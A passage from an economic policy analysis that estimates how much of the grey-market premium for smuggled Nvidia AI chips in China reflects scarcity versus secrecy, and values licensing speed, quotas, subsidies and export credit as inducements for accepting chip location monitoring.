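A larger price gap lowers the reservation inducement, so treating the premium as the value of secrecy also gets its effect on inducements backwards. The invented laboratory with a hidden project needed $22,000 to give up smuggled chips when they cost $30,000 more than governed ones. If the gap were $306,000, the same calculation would give −$254,000, and the laboratory would give up smuggled B300s without an inducement. It would still have the project, though, and would probably move it to older or domestic chips.

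Those cheaper chips are another reason to doubt that buyers are paying for secrecy. A buyer in China who cared only about avoiding American monitoring could use Huawei's processors and save most of the $3 million. Anyone who buys a B300 instead is paying for its speed and Nvidia's software, which Chinese developers know well. Secrecy could still add to the price for a buyer who needs a large, secret training run, because domestic chips are a poor substitute for that purpose.

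Buyers of smuggled hardware do hide it, but mostly from US authorities. Pan and colleagues found that many Chinese technology companies avoided putting Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of US sanctions. But the Shanghai borrower gave its rack's serial number in documents for Chinese regulators, and Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese public institutions have listed banned chips in their procurement records. A licensed company would not fear punishment for having the chips, so these buyers' secrecy is weak evidence of whether it would object to a location check.

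### What the premium has to cover

Someone who sells a smuggled server must recover what he paid for it and make up for the servers that never arrive. Let *s* be the share of shipments that the authorities seize, *C* the smuggler's cost per server and *M* his margin on each server he delivers. He breaks even when

*M* = *C* × *s* / (1 − *s*)

With *C* at $550,000, a smuggler needs a margin of about $61,000 per server, or $7,600 per chip, to cover a seizure rate of 10 per cent. In Taiwan, the authorities seized 56 servers before the group could ship them, while 74 got through, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*. Covering that 43 per cent seizure rate would take a margin of about $416,000 per server, or $52,000 per chip. If the group paid full price for the seized servers, it lost about $31 million on them, more than the $21 million it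 is accused of making on the others. The case probably overstates the usual rate, because smugglers who succeed don't appear in indictments. The premium of late 2025, about $75,000 per server, would have covered a seizure rate of about 13 per cent, with nothing left for other costs or profit.

People who risk prison also want compensation. Prosecutors are seeking five years for an Nvidia manager whom they accuse of organising the shipments with eight others. According to PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation*, agents in an American case over $160 million worth of H100s and H200s seized more than $50 million in chips and cash, and the three defendants face maximum sentences of 10 or 20 years. Suppose each of the nine people in Taiwan had put their chance of prison at 20 per cent and thought prison as bad as losing $5 million. Their combined expected loss would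 be $9 million, or about $8,700 per chip on the 1,040 chips they tried to ship. With the allowance for seizures, the smuggler's cost and risk come to between $8,000 and $61,000 per chip. Freight probably adds little for a machine this expensive.

Nvidia gives no service or support for smuggled systems, so buyers pay less for them than they would with support. Buyers can replace some of this support. Grey-market vendors have offered testing and after-sales service since at least May 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*, and Gamers Nexus's *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) shows independent workshops that salvage parts from broken boards. If the remaining loss were worth a tenth of the authorised price, it would be about $7,000 on a B300. An analyst has to add this loss to the observed premium, because buyers would have paid that much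 more for a supported machine.

Neither adjustment comes close to explaining $306,000, so the rest has to be scarcity, secrecy or both. Scarcity lets holders charge whatever the keenest bidders will pay, because more people want the chips than can have them. The B300's history helps to separate the two, since a smuggled B300 was just as free of monitoring in late 2025, when the premium was $9,000, as it was a year later. Supply tightened in between. The first big jump followed the arrest in March of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, who has pleaded not guilty to diverting about $2.5 billion of servers. The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) attributes the squeeze to that prosecution and the fear it spread among brokers. Demand grew at the same time, because Chinese companies were selling far more AI services.

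Prices outside China support the same reading. Thousands of B300s reportedly went up for resale after the November rule, and rents for some advanced chips in Southeast Asia fell (Stan, 2026, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). A new owner could probably have removed any monitoring feature on most of those machines. If buyers everywhere valued unmonitored compute highly, the sellers would not have needed to offer discounts.

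### How premiums moved when supply changed

Prices for other chips are further tests, because in each case the supply of chips or the lawful alternatives changed while monitoring stayed much the same.

In 2024 unmonitored compute was cheaper in China than ordinary compute in the United States. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Chinese data centres charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, against about $10 in the United States. The A100 was already under export controls, so the Chinese data centres had no authorised supply of new ones. Their prices were lower apparently because smugglers had brought in so many chips. Chinese companies could also rent abroad at that time, so the same customers could choose either option.

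Some tenants may have valued secrecy even though the rent was low. Landlords who compete for customers charge close to their costs, so a tenant willing to pay $20 an hour to keep its work private would still have paid $6. The low rent shows that a market can supply unmonitored compute without a premium.

In April 2025 the United States stopped sales of the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China, and demand for smuggled B200s soared. In July, Nvidia announced that Washington would soon grant licences for the H20 again, and Tom's Hardware reported that the black market had quietened. Some buyers had evidently been using smuggled chips as a replacement for lawful ones. They were ready to return to the H20 even though Nvidia and the American licensing office would know about the sale, so they were not determined to hide their purchases.

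The test is imperfect because the H20 had no location check, so buyers gave up only the anonymity of the purchase. Traders were also reacting to an announcement, before any new H20s had arrived. Other buyers stayed with smuggled chips, and DIGITIMES reported that demand for the B200, H100 and H200 remained strong. Those chips are much faster than the H20, so these buyers could have been paying for speed.

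In January 2026, the prices of licensed and smuggled H200s in China could be compared almost directly. Washington had just approved licensed sales, and Nvidia had set a price of about $27,000 per chip, or about 1.5 million yuan for eight. Lahiri (2026) reports in *Nvidia Chips Fetch Record Premiums On China's Black Market* that resellers were asking about 2.3 million yuan for a server with eight smuggled H200s, a premium of about 50 per cent. The difference was about $14,000 per chip. The true premium was probably smaller, because the licensed price appears to cover a module of eight chips and the smuggled price a complete server.

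Buyers paid the $14,000 difference between smuggled and licensed H200s largely to get a chip immediately instead of waiting for one that might never come, because Chinese customs officials were holding the licensed chips at the border. Companies had ordered more than 2 million for 2026 when Nvidia had only about 700,000, which suggests that they were willing to accept the licence conditions. If both kinds of chip had been available, the difference would have been good evidence of what buyers would pay to avoid those conditions.

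The price of old A100 servers gives the clearest measure of scarcity. A server built on the A100, a 2020 chip, cost about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 and as much as 600,000 by the middle of 2026. If each server held eight chips, the increase was up to about $7,300 per chip. Smuggled Blackwell chips had become scarce and licensed H200s were stuck at the border, so buyers fell back on older hardware. The A100 itself had not changed, and its owners were no better hidden than before. Nvidia's RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card, also rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 in the same months. The likely cause of these simultaneous increases is a shortage of computing power.

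### How many years of rent $3 million would buy

Freedom Bunker compares the Chinese price of a B300 server with the cost of renting one in the United States. Liquid Compute, a price tracker, put the American rent at $7.19 per chip per hour in late November, down from $7.72 in October. Renting eight chips costs about $57.50 an hour, so $3 million would pay for about 52,000 hours, or six years of continuous use, which is probably longer than the chips would stay useful.

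The comparison leaves out several things that matter to the buyer. Many Chinese companies cannot rent B300s in large numbers under the new rules, so the American rental price may not be available to them. Rent also covers electricity, the building and staff, which the owner of a smuggled server has to pay for separately. The purchase looks worse still because a tenant pays month by month. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, $3 million today would cover about nine years of American rent, rather than six.

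Resale value could make the purchase look much better. A company that bought a server for 7 million yuan in April could in principle have sold it for 22 million in November. One trader told the *New York Post* that the price might reach $4.5 million within two months, according to World Journal. Some buyers may therefore be speculating on the price, which would make their bids even weaker evidence of how much they value secrecy. The comparison also depends on the rental rate. SpaceX reportedly charged $10 to $12 per chip-hour for small clusters of B200s and B300s after a price cut, and at $11 the $3 million would cover less than four years of rent.

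By the same arithmetic, an American buyer who rented out a $550,000 server constantly at $57.50 an hour would take in the purchase price in about 13 months. Four years of rent would be worth about $1.7 million today, before running costs. The authorised price therefore appears to be well below what the machine can earn even in the United States, perhaps because Nvidia's partners cannot supply everyone who wants one at that price. That may also be why some American listings reach $1.2 million. Part of the Chinese premium is thus a gap between the authorised price and the chip's earning power, which exists everywhere, with or without export controls.

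Rents inside China make a better comparison, because the same buyers can choose to rent or own there, and neither option involves American monitoring. In April, according to Pan and colleagues, a one-year contract for a B300 server cost up to 190,000 yuan a month. The purchase price of 7 million yuan equalled about 37 months of that rent, which is reasonable for a chip that lasts a few years. The November price would equal nearly ten years of rent at the April rate. Rents have risen since then, and one reseller reported an increase of nearly 10 per cent since the middle of November, but nobody has published current rents.

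A *Financial Times* survey in mid-2026 found that rents in China matched or exceeded American ones, according to Tom's Hardware. By then, owners of smuggled servers could sell them for at least twice the American price. If tenants had been paying a lot for secrecy, rents should also have been much higher than in America. But some tenants may have been paying old rates on machines their landlords had bought cheaply, and renting is less private than owning because a tenant has to trust its landlord.

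### Bounds on the secrecy component

The part of the grey-market premium that pays for secrecy could be as low as zero. In 2024, tenants in China rented unmonitored A100s for less than Americans paid for ordinary ones, and supply could plausibly explain every later rise in the premium.

The useful prices for an upper bound are those from the months when smuggled chips were easy to get. In late 2025, a buyer who only just thought a B300 worth its price paid about $9,000 more than the American price and gave up Nvidia's support, worth perhaps $6,000 at the time. In return he got a chip he could not lawfully buy and freedom from monitoring. Together these were worth about $15,000 to him, so freedom from monitoring alone was worth at most that much. If the American price was nearer to $400,000 per server, as the *Financial Times* reported, the limit rises to about $27,000.

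The same calculation gives about $17,000 for the H200 in January 2026 and up to about $24,000 for the B200 in July 2025. An upper bound of $30,000 per chip, about a tenth of the November premium, is slightly above all of these estimates.

| Part of the B300 premium in late November 2026 | Dollars per chip |
|---|---|
| Observed premium | 306,000 |
| Added for missing warranty and support | 7,000 |
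| Total to explain | 313,000 |
| Smuggler's cost and risk | 8,000–61,000 |
| Secrecy | 0–30,000 |
| Scarcity, as the remainder | 222,000–305,000 |

The upper bound could be too low if either of two assumptions is wrong. The first is that buyers value secrecy no more now than they did in 2025. The US government has become much more active against smuggling, so buyers might now pay more to avoid detection, though mostly because they fear punishment for having the chip. The second is that scarcity did not change who buys. When only a few servers reach Shenzhen, the highest bidders get them, and some may bid high because they have a secret project. A larger part of the November price would then be payment for secrecy. The rise in A100 prices is evidence against this, because ordinary buyers were clearly competing for whatever they could find.

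The $30,000 bound also doesn't measure what unmonitored compute is worth to the most determined buyers. In late 2025, a laboratory whose hidden project was worth $60,000 per chip would have paid the same premium as a video company with nothing to hide. The bound applies to what secrecy adds to the market price, so it is not a ceiling on *h* for a buyer trying to evade monitoring. It probably overstates *h* for most barred buyers.

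The price difference between governed and ungoverned versions of the same chip would directly measure the value of secrecy if both were lawfully on sale to the same buyers, with the same warranty and delivery date, and if owners could not simply remove the governing feature. A dealer in Kuala Lumpur or Dubai could then vary the discount on the governed chip from month to month, much as the American car insurer varied its discount for drivers who accepted a tracking device. If half the buyers chose the governed chip at a discount of $1,000, the middle buyer's reservation inducement would be $1,000. No one sells such a pair today. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does not create one, because an owner can delete the agent.

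## What faster licences and larger quotas are worth

No dealer sells that pair of chips, so an analyst can only set limits on what buyers would pay to avoid monitoring. The benefits a government can offer in return are easier to price. A faster licence gives a buyer extra months of use, which an analyst can value at chip rental rates. A more certain licence reduces the risk of ending up with no chips, and a larger quota brings chips the buyer could not otherwise have had. All of these benefits belong in the inducement, *I*.

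### Six months saved on a B300

Suppose accepting governed chips would get a Malaysian cloud firm its licence for B300s six months (4,380 hours) sooner. If the firm rents out each chip for 70 per cent of those hours at $7.19 an hour, the American rate that Liquid Compute recorded in late November 2026, it earns about $22,000 in extra revenue per chip.

The $7.19 rate is near the bottom of the published range. Thunder Compute (2026), a GPU rental company, collected on-demand list prices from five providers in October, which ranged from $7.10 an hour at Modal to $17.80 at AWS. *B300 Rental Cost in 2026* (Narahari, 2026), written for the rental marketplace Akash, uses a market median of $8.31 from August. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied price of $10.85 on 28 November. Large customers usually pay less than list prices, so $7.19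 is a sensible, cautious figure. Each extra dollar an hour adds about $3,100 to six months of rent.

The 70 per cent utilisation figure may also be conservative. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), on-demand capacity for every type of GPU had sold out by early 2026. A chip that was busy 95 per cent of the time would bring in about $30,000.

The analyst has to subtract from this income the costs that the firm avoids while it waits. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* calculates the hourly cost of owning the chip from the server's price, power, data-centre space and the cost of capital. The table assumes that power, space, repairs and staff cost $1 for every hour the chip is installed. It also assumes that the firm pays on delivery, so a six-month delay saves it the cost of capital on its $69,000 for that period, at 10 per cent a year. The chip's price is assumed to fall evenly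 to zero over six years, which makes a later purchase cheaper.

| Worth of six months saved | Dollars per chip |
|---|---|
| Rent at $7.19 an hour, 70 per cent busy | 22,045 |
| Power, space, repairs and staff | −4,380 |
| Interest saved by paying later | −3,450 |
| Fall in the chip's price during the wait | −5,750 |
| Net worth | 8,465 |

Each month saved is worth a net $1,411, or about 12 per cent of the chip's price. Saving one month would therefore cover even the highest estimate for a location check, $1,380. Covering the highest estimate for workload reports, $15,900, would take about 11 months.

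The last two deductions depend on when the firm pays. If it has already paid and the chips are in a warehouse, neither applies, and the delay costs about $17,700. The chip's ageing does not add to that figure, because a chip in service would have aged just as much. Other losses count only if the wait itself causes them, for example when a customer signs a three-year contract with a rival.

A rising price is another such loss, and prices rose in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in which rents for every GPU model were 9 to 143 per cent above the level that an even six-year decline would predict. The American price of a B300 server also rose by about $50,000 within a few months, or $6,250 per chip. If that happened again during the wait, the firm would pay $6,250 more for its chip instead of $5,750 less,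 and saving six months would be worth about $20,500.

This assumes that the licence is what delays the chips. If the manufacturer has a six-month queue and the firm can apply for its licence while it waits, a faster licence saves no time.

### Certainty and quota

Certainty is worth the fall in the chance of refusal times the profit at stake. To estimate the profit, suppose the B300's rent and resale value both fall each year by a sixth of their starting level. Over four years the chip would then earn about $80,000 after operating costs, in today's money. The firm could sell it for a third of its original price, worth about $16,000 today. After paying $69,000, the firm would have a profit of about $26,500.

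If accepting monitoring cut the chance of refusal from 20 to 5 per cent, the added certainty would be worth about $4,000 per chip. It would be worth more to a firm that builds its data centre before it has a licence, because refusal would also leave it with an empty building, and less to a firm that could earn nearly as much with chips from another supplier.

Speed and certainty overlap, since months saved matter only if the licence would have come in the end. Let *x* be the chance of refusal without the offer, *y* the chance with it, *P* the profit on a chip and *T* the worth of the time saved. The two benefits together are worth

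(*x* − *y*) × *P* + (1 − *x*) × *T*

With the figures above, this is 0.15 × 26,500 + 0.8 × 8,465, or about $10,800 per chip. That is many times what a location check would cost a legitimate buyer, but about half the $22,000 that the invented laboratory with a hidden project needed.

The value of a larger quota per monitored chip is the profit on the extra chips divided by the number of chips the buyer agrees to have monitored. Suppose a firm may buy 1,000 chips, or 1,500 if it lets all of them be monitored. The extra 500 add about $13.3 million in profit, or $8,800 per monitored chip. If the firm wanted only 800 chips, the larger quota would be worth nothing to it.

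The result depends heavily on future rents. If they fell twice as fast, the chip would have no value after three years and the firm would lose about $15,000 on it, so a larger quota would be worthless. Where chips are scarce, a quota could be worth far more. At November 2026 grey-market prices, a Chinese company would save about $306,000 on each B300 it could buy lawfully. No American rule offers such a quota, and Congress is moving towards tighter controls. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of comparable chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

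### Approved operators under the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came close to a general bargain of this kind. It placed countries in tiers and limited how much computing power some of them could receive. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, described the aim as giving companies and countries access to the largest clusters if they accepted certain security conditions.

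Small orders were exempt from the licence requirement. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts the limit at more than 24 million units of total processing performance, so the exemption covered more than 1,500 H100s. It depended on order size, so it gave buyers no reason to accept monitoring.

The reward for accepting security conditions was a status called Data Center Validated End User. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) explains that under validated end-user schemes, a company earns trust through a compliance review and gets a steadier supply. Suppose an operator wants 3,000 B300s a year in a country whose limit would leave it 2,000. Approval would be worth $26.5 million on the extra 1,000 chips. If it also brought the speed and certainty of the earlier example, it would add about $21.5 million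 on the other 2,000. The total would be about $48 million, or $16,000 for each of the 3,000 chips.

Exporters were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. Operators that had spent money on qualifying gained no advantage from it. National Law Review (2026) lists the operator status and the country tiers among the parts that BIS formally removed in November 2026.

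### Licensed H200s for China

The H200 rule of January 2026 offered more certainty. Until then BIS had reviewed such exports to China with a presumption of denial, refusing them unless the applicant gave a strong reason not to. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips below set limits on processing performance and memory speed. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result.

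Most of the conditions fall on the seller. It must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for chips, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. For each product, the computing power exported to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. The buyer must describe its security and its customer checks, and disclose any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries. If it rents out the chips, it may not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users.

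These conditions make the H200 a weakly governed chip. BIS learns who will use the chips before they leave, but the rule does not require a location check once they arrive. The burden on a buyer with ordinary aims is therefore modest.

In January a smuggled H200 cost about $14,000 more than a licensed one. If the rule cut the chance of refusal from 95 to 50 per cent, it would have been worth about $6,300 per chip to a company that would otherwise have bought from a smuggler. Beijing then held up the imports, and Nvidia has since stopped the sales, so most companies never received that benefit.

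Two features would have limited the bargain even without Beijing's involvement. All Chinese customers share the 50 per cent cap, so a company can't win a larger share by accepting stricter monitoring. The presumption of denial also remains for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. ByteDance could hope for H200s in China but not in Johor, Malaysia, although American officials would probably find a site there easier to inspect.

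### The March 2026 draft

A draft rule from early 2026 is the clearest example of lighter licensing offered in exchange for monitoring. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters on 5 March that installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could avoid a licence if the exporter monitored the chips and the recipient used software that stopped them from being linked to others in a cluster.

Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes the benefit for small orders as faster approval instead of an exemption. With the earlier figures, an exemption is worth about $12,100 per chip to a buyer because it removes a 20 per cent chance of refusal and a six-month wait. Faster approval with the same chance of refusal is worth about $6,800 per chip.

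Either inducement must be worth more to a buyer than the earnings lost to the clustering ban. The example chip's rent over four years is worth about $108,000 today, before operating costs. After paying the highest estimated cost of a location check, a buyer would gain from the exemption only if the ban cut its chips' earnings by less than about 10 per cent. Under accelerated approval the limit would be about 5 per cent. A hospital running finished models that fit on a single chip might lose almost nothing. A laboratory that trains one model across hundreds of chips would lose most of their value to it, and would apply for an ordinary licence instead. The offer would therefore have attracted mainly the buyers who worried regulators least.

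Larger buyers would have faced demands instead of rewards. Firms wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their government, and installations of up to 200,000 could have required visits by American officials. For larger installations, Washington was considering making foreign countries invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. Tom's Hardware reckoned that matching every dollar spent at home with one spent in America would double the buyer's costs. That estimate seems too high, because the buyer would own the American investment. If the investment earned five percentage points a year less than it would elsewhere, the condition would cost about $10,900 per $69,000 chip over four years.

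Fudan University's analysis is more hostile, arguing that even the small-buyer exemption would have let Washington see where European and Asian research servers were and how they were operated. Medium-sized buyers might have had to disclose their tenants, and even the design of the models they ran. A buyer who agreed would put the cost of monitoring, *c*, near the top of the range for workload reports, where $12,100 might not be enough.

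The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, before anyone's reaction to it could be tested. Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* reported that the draft was already the sixth version and quoted a White House official who said it did not reflect President Trump's position.

### The November 2026 rule

In the five countries where the November rule introduced licences, recipients with an American headquarters or parent do not need one if the exporter files a monthly report listing the parties and their parents, the destination, the product and the quantity. On the same assumptions as before, avoiding the licence is worth about $12,100 per chip. An American cloud company with 5,000 B300s in Johor would have an advantage of about $60 million over a Malaysian rival.

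The Malaysian firm cannot earn this advantage by accepting the same reports or adding a location check, because the exemption depends on nationality. It can apply for a licence, which BIS decides case by case. According to National Law Review, BIS will consider American security and foreign policy, how well the country's export controls work and how closely it cooperates on enforcement. A single firm controls little of this. A licensing officer might still favour a firm with governed chips, but the firm has no promise on which to base an estimate.

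The remote-access threshold of about 750 H100s is in a separate part of the rule, and WilmerHale notes that it also applies to sites run by American companies. Oracle could therefore import chips into Malaysia without a licence but still need one to let ByteDance use them remotely.

This part of the rule encourages disclosure only by penalising data centres that don't disclose. If a data centre will not or cannot say enough about its customers, the law presumes that its supplier knows of a forbidden use. The supplier then has to resolve the doubt or obtain a licence, and many would probably refuse the order. The data centre therefore risks losing the profit on every future chip. It may also risk its loans, since Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises lenders to check borrowers' compliance and widen the conditions that trigger a default.

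Nvidia offers a more direct exchange than the government does. Downing reports that Southeast Asian providers must use Fleet Intelligence tracking to become official Nvidia cloud partners, and that Nvidia had cut its list of authorised Asian buyers by more than half. Partner status is worth up to $26,500 per chip to a firm that cannot get B300s without it, but only about $6,900 if the firm could buy them from a reseller for 10 per cent more.

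### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which would require some form of monitoring for exported AI chips, was not yet law in early December 2026, but its chances were good. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put it in the final package. Congress still had to vote on the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

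The first version of the bill, which Rep. Huizenga's office published as *Chip Security Act* (2025), included a finding that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls, with "streamlined and larger shipments" to more countries. That would mean both faster licences and larger quotas. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, similarly argues that without location checks, BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which drives customers to Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling.

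The operative wording is much weaker. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version for the House defence bill, requires the Commerce Department to study possible mechanisms and report within 210 days. The report must include "any recommendations" for more flexibility over where chips with such mechanisms may go. Commerce could recommend nothing, and it would not have to act on any recommendation it made. Eastland's sources said the bills had changed little in the final negotiations, so the enacted text is unlikely to go much further.

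Huizenga's text could still help buyers by lowering *c*. It lets Commerce choose among mechanisms such as on-site audits, an American company's attestation that it controls the chips, and timed location checks. Commerce can vary these by region and by buyer, so a trusted buyer might face only an occasional inventory. The text does not direct Commerce to require an off-switch or any location check that needs new hardware.

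The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), notes that licence applications carry no presumption of approval today and expects the bill to increase the number of refusals. The increase is probably small, since CBO also expects very few additional people and companies to face penalties. Each extra percentage point in the chance of refusal would cost the Malaysian firm about $265 per chip.

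A buyer could place some value on the vague promise of flexibility. A one-in-eight chance that location checks would eventually bring the full $10,800 of speed and certainty would roughly cover the cost of the most expensive check. That would make the requirement easier for a buyer to accept, though the check would still be a condition of sale and not an inducement.

### Whether buyers believe the burden will stay

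These inducements count as benefits in the buyer's calculation, though a critic could object that the government is only offering to lift a burden it imposed. A buyer loses as much from six months without a B300 whether the cause is a licensing office or a shortage of memory chips.

A fast lane for governed chips is worth $8,465 per chip only because the ordinary lane is six months slower, so legitimate buyers who stay in the ordinary lane lose that amount on each chip. If 100,000 chips a year went through the ordinary lane, the loss would be about $850 million a year. CBO puts the average cost of a BIS employee at $240,000 a year, so ten more would cost $2.4 million. If they brought 100,000 chips into use one month sooner, buyers would gain about $141 million. But that would help governed and ungoverned buyers equally and reduce the inducement, so the government would have a reason to keep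 the ordinary lane slow.

Supporters of location checks would reply that smuggling makes the burden necessary. If BIS would have to delay shipments to Malaysia anyway until it could rule out diversion, then a check that removes the doubt does save time. This defence is much stronger for a control aimed at a known smuggling route than for one that covers friendly countries generally. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a former Biden administration official, thought the March draft could help against diversion, but objected that its requirements applied globally and seemed to give Washington bargaining power over allies.

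The burden also has to last long enough for relief to be worth something. A buyer who expects BIS to drop a licence requirement in two months will not pay for a licence that comes six months sooner. For a single order, only the next few months matter, because a later rule change does not undo the time already saved.

Approved-operator status is more vulnerable to a change in the rules, since a company has to spend money first and collects the benefit over several years. Suppose qualifying costs $15 million and is worth $10.8 million a year on 1,000 chips. If the licensing rule has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, the company can expect about $33 million over four years, before discounting. If the chance is 50 per cent, it can expect only about $10 million, so applying would lose money.

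Recent events support the lower figure for rules that affect friendly countries. BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule four months after issuing it, and the March draft disappeared eight days after Reuters described it. In July 2026 the US government exempted G42 and several American companies in the UAE from licence requirements as part of a wider political bargain, so a buyer may also hope that its government will negotiate relief from the rules.

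The November rule also has weaknesses. BIS announced that it issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. The firm also doubts that BIS has legal authority for every part of the rule. BIS had previously said that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had asked Congress for a law to change that, but the law did not pass. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that BIS is still taking comments on the rule.

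The defence bill could make part of this burden more durable, because a statute is harder to withdraw than a regulation. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act also contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies. But the burden a Malaysian firm would accept monitoring to escape is the licence requirement for the five countries, which is still only a BIS rule.

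## What subsidies and vendor support are worth

Relief from a licence requirement loses its value if the requirement ends, but financial help does not. A government or manufacturer can provide that help through lower prices, cheaper electricity, cheaper loans, free computing time or better support. The estimates below use the same $69,000 B300 and 10 per cent discount rate as before. They depend on assumed interest rates, power use and failure rates, so they are accurate only to within a factor of about two.

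A price discount is the easiest inducement to value, since a dollar off the price is worth a dollar. Ten per cent off a B300 is $6,900, five times the highest estimate for the cost of a location check. The buyer gets the discount immediately and does not have to rely on a promise, but afterwards has no financial reason to keep the monitoring software running. A government can withdraw benefits that arrive over time, such as cheap power or repairs, if the buyer stops reporting.

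### Cheap electricity and China's subsidy for domestic chips

Suppose a B300 draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and runs all year. A price cut of 5.6 US cents per kilowatt-hour would save its owner about $980 a year, or $3,100 over four years. This is less than 5 per cent of the chip's price.

Some Chinese provinces already offer a cut of that size, but only for unmonitored compute. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have halved the industrial electricity price to 0.4 yuan (5.6 cents) for data centres that use domestic chips. The provinces also pay cash, reportedly enough to run a data centre for about a year. The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development* lists ByteDance,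 Alibaba and Tencent among the companies that benefit.

Part of the discount makes up for the domestic chips' higher power use, which is reportedly 30 to 50 per cent above that of Nvidia's H20. One kilowatt of Nvidia hardware, roughly an H100 with its cooling, uses about $980 of electricity a year at the full Chinese price. Domestic chips doing the same work would use $1,280 to $1,470 worth, and the discount halves that bill. Over four years the discount is worth $2,000 to $2,300, of which $900 to $1,600 covers the extra consumption. The gap in power use is probably wider for Nvidia's newer chips, and a domestic chip that needed twice the power would cancel the whole discount.

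The cash is harder to value because it is unclear what "running" a data centre covers. If it means only electricity, the payment is worth about $640 to $740 for the same amount of work. If it also includes space, repairs and staff, the payment could be worth as much as the $8,760 a year assumed earlier for a B300. The whole subsidy is therefore worth about $2,700 to $11,100 for each Nvidia chip that a company does without.

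For a company whose best unmonitored option is a domestic chip, this amount adds directly to the reservation inducement, *R*. A licensed H200 cost about $27,000 in January 2026, so an American offer would need to be worth an extra 10 to 41 per cent of the chip's price just to offset the Chinese one. Because the provinces have plenty of generating capacity, the discount may cost them less than it is worth to the companies. For licensed imports, Beijing's instructions to buy domestic chips probably matter more than the subsidy, but the subsidy also makes domestic chips more attractive than smuggled ones.

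### Export credit and loan guarantees

The main American offer is finance from the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), which insures and guarantees medium-term loans for exports of AI hardware and software and can lend directly for longer projects. A guarantee commits EXIM to repay the lender if the borrower cannot, so the lender can charge less interest. According to *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the wider American AI Exports Program is meant for deals that meet security requirements approved by the US government. Those requirements could include location checks, which would make the credit an inducement to accept them.

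The analyst can value cheap credit by adding up the interest it saves. Suppose a guarantee lets a Malaysian cloud firm borrow 85 per cent of the price of a B300, or $58,650, at 7 per cent instead of 10. If the firm repays the loan in four equal yearly instalments, it saves $1,760 in the first year and $440 in the last. Before subtracting any fee EXIM charges, the savings are worth about $3,650 today, or roughly $1,220 for each percentage point.

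The loan could also cover the building. A data centre's structure, power and cooling cost about 30 per cent as much as the computing hardware inside it, based on estimates by Manish Gangwar of the Indian School of Business in Business Standard's *What does it cost to build an AI data centre in India?* (2026). A guarantee covering both the hardware and the building would be worth about $4,750 per chip.

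EXIM has loosened its rules on foreign-made parts, which it says increases its support by roughly a third. In the example, this raises the loan from $44,000 to $58,650 per chip and saves about $900 in interest. A firm that could not otherwise borrow gains much more, because the loan lets it buy chips it would have gone without. The earlier estimate of $26,500 in profit per chip is a better measure of that firm's gain.

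The foreign buyer may not receive all of this. The programme's benefits go to export packages that the Commerce Department designates, and include referrals for federal financing and priority in licensing reviews, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In November the administration was preparing to name more than two dozen American companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, as "national champions" (Hindustan Times, *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*). A champion that faces little competition could keep much of the benefit as profit.

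EXIM's lending capacity is unlikely to be the limit. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* reports that EXIM has more than $100 billion in unused capacity. At $58,650 per chip, that would finance about 1.7 million B300s, although other exporters need the money too.

### Public computing time

A government can also subsidise computing time. India does this through the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme in which private companies bid to supply GPU hours and the government pays part of the price for approved users. Telecom Live's *Nvidia B200 GPU prices fall 10% in IndiaAI tender* (2026) reports that the lowest bid for a B200 fell in April to 290.70 rupees an hour, or about $3.23 at an assumed rate of 90 rupees to the dollar. Some bidders doubted that such prices could last.

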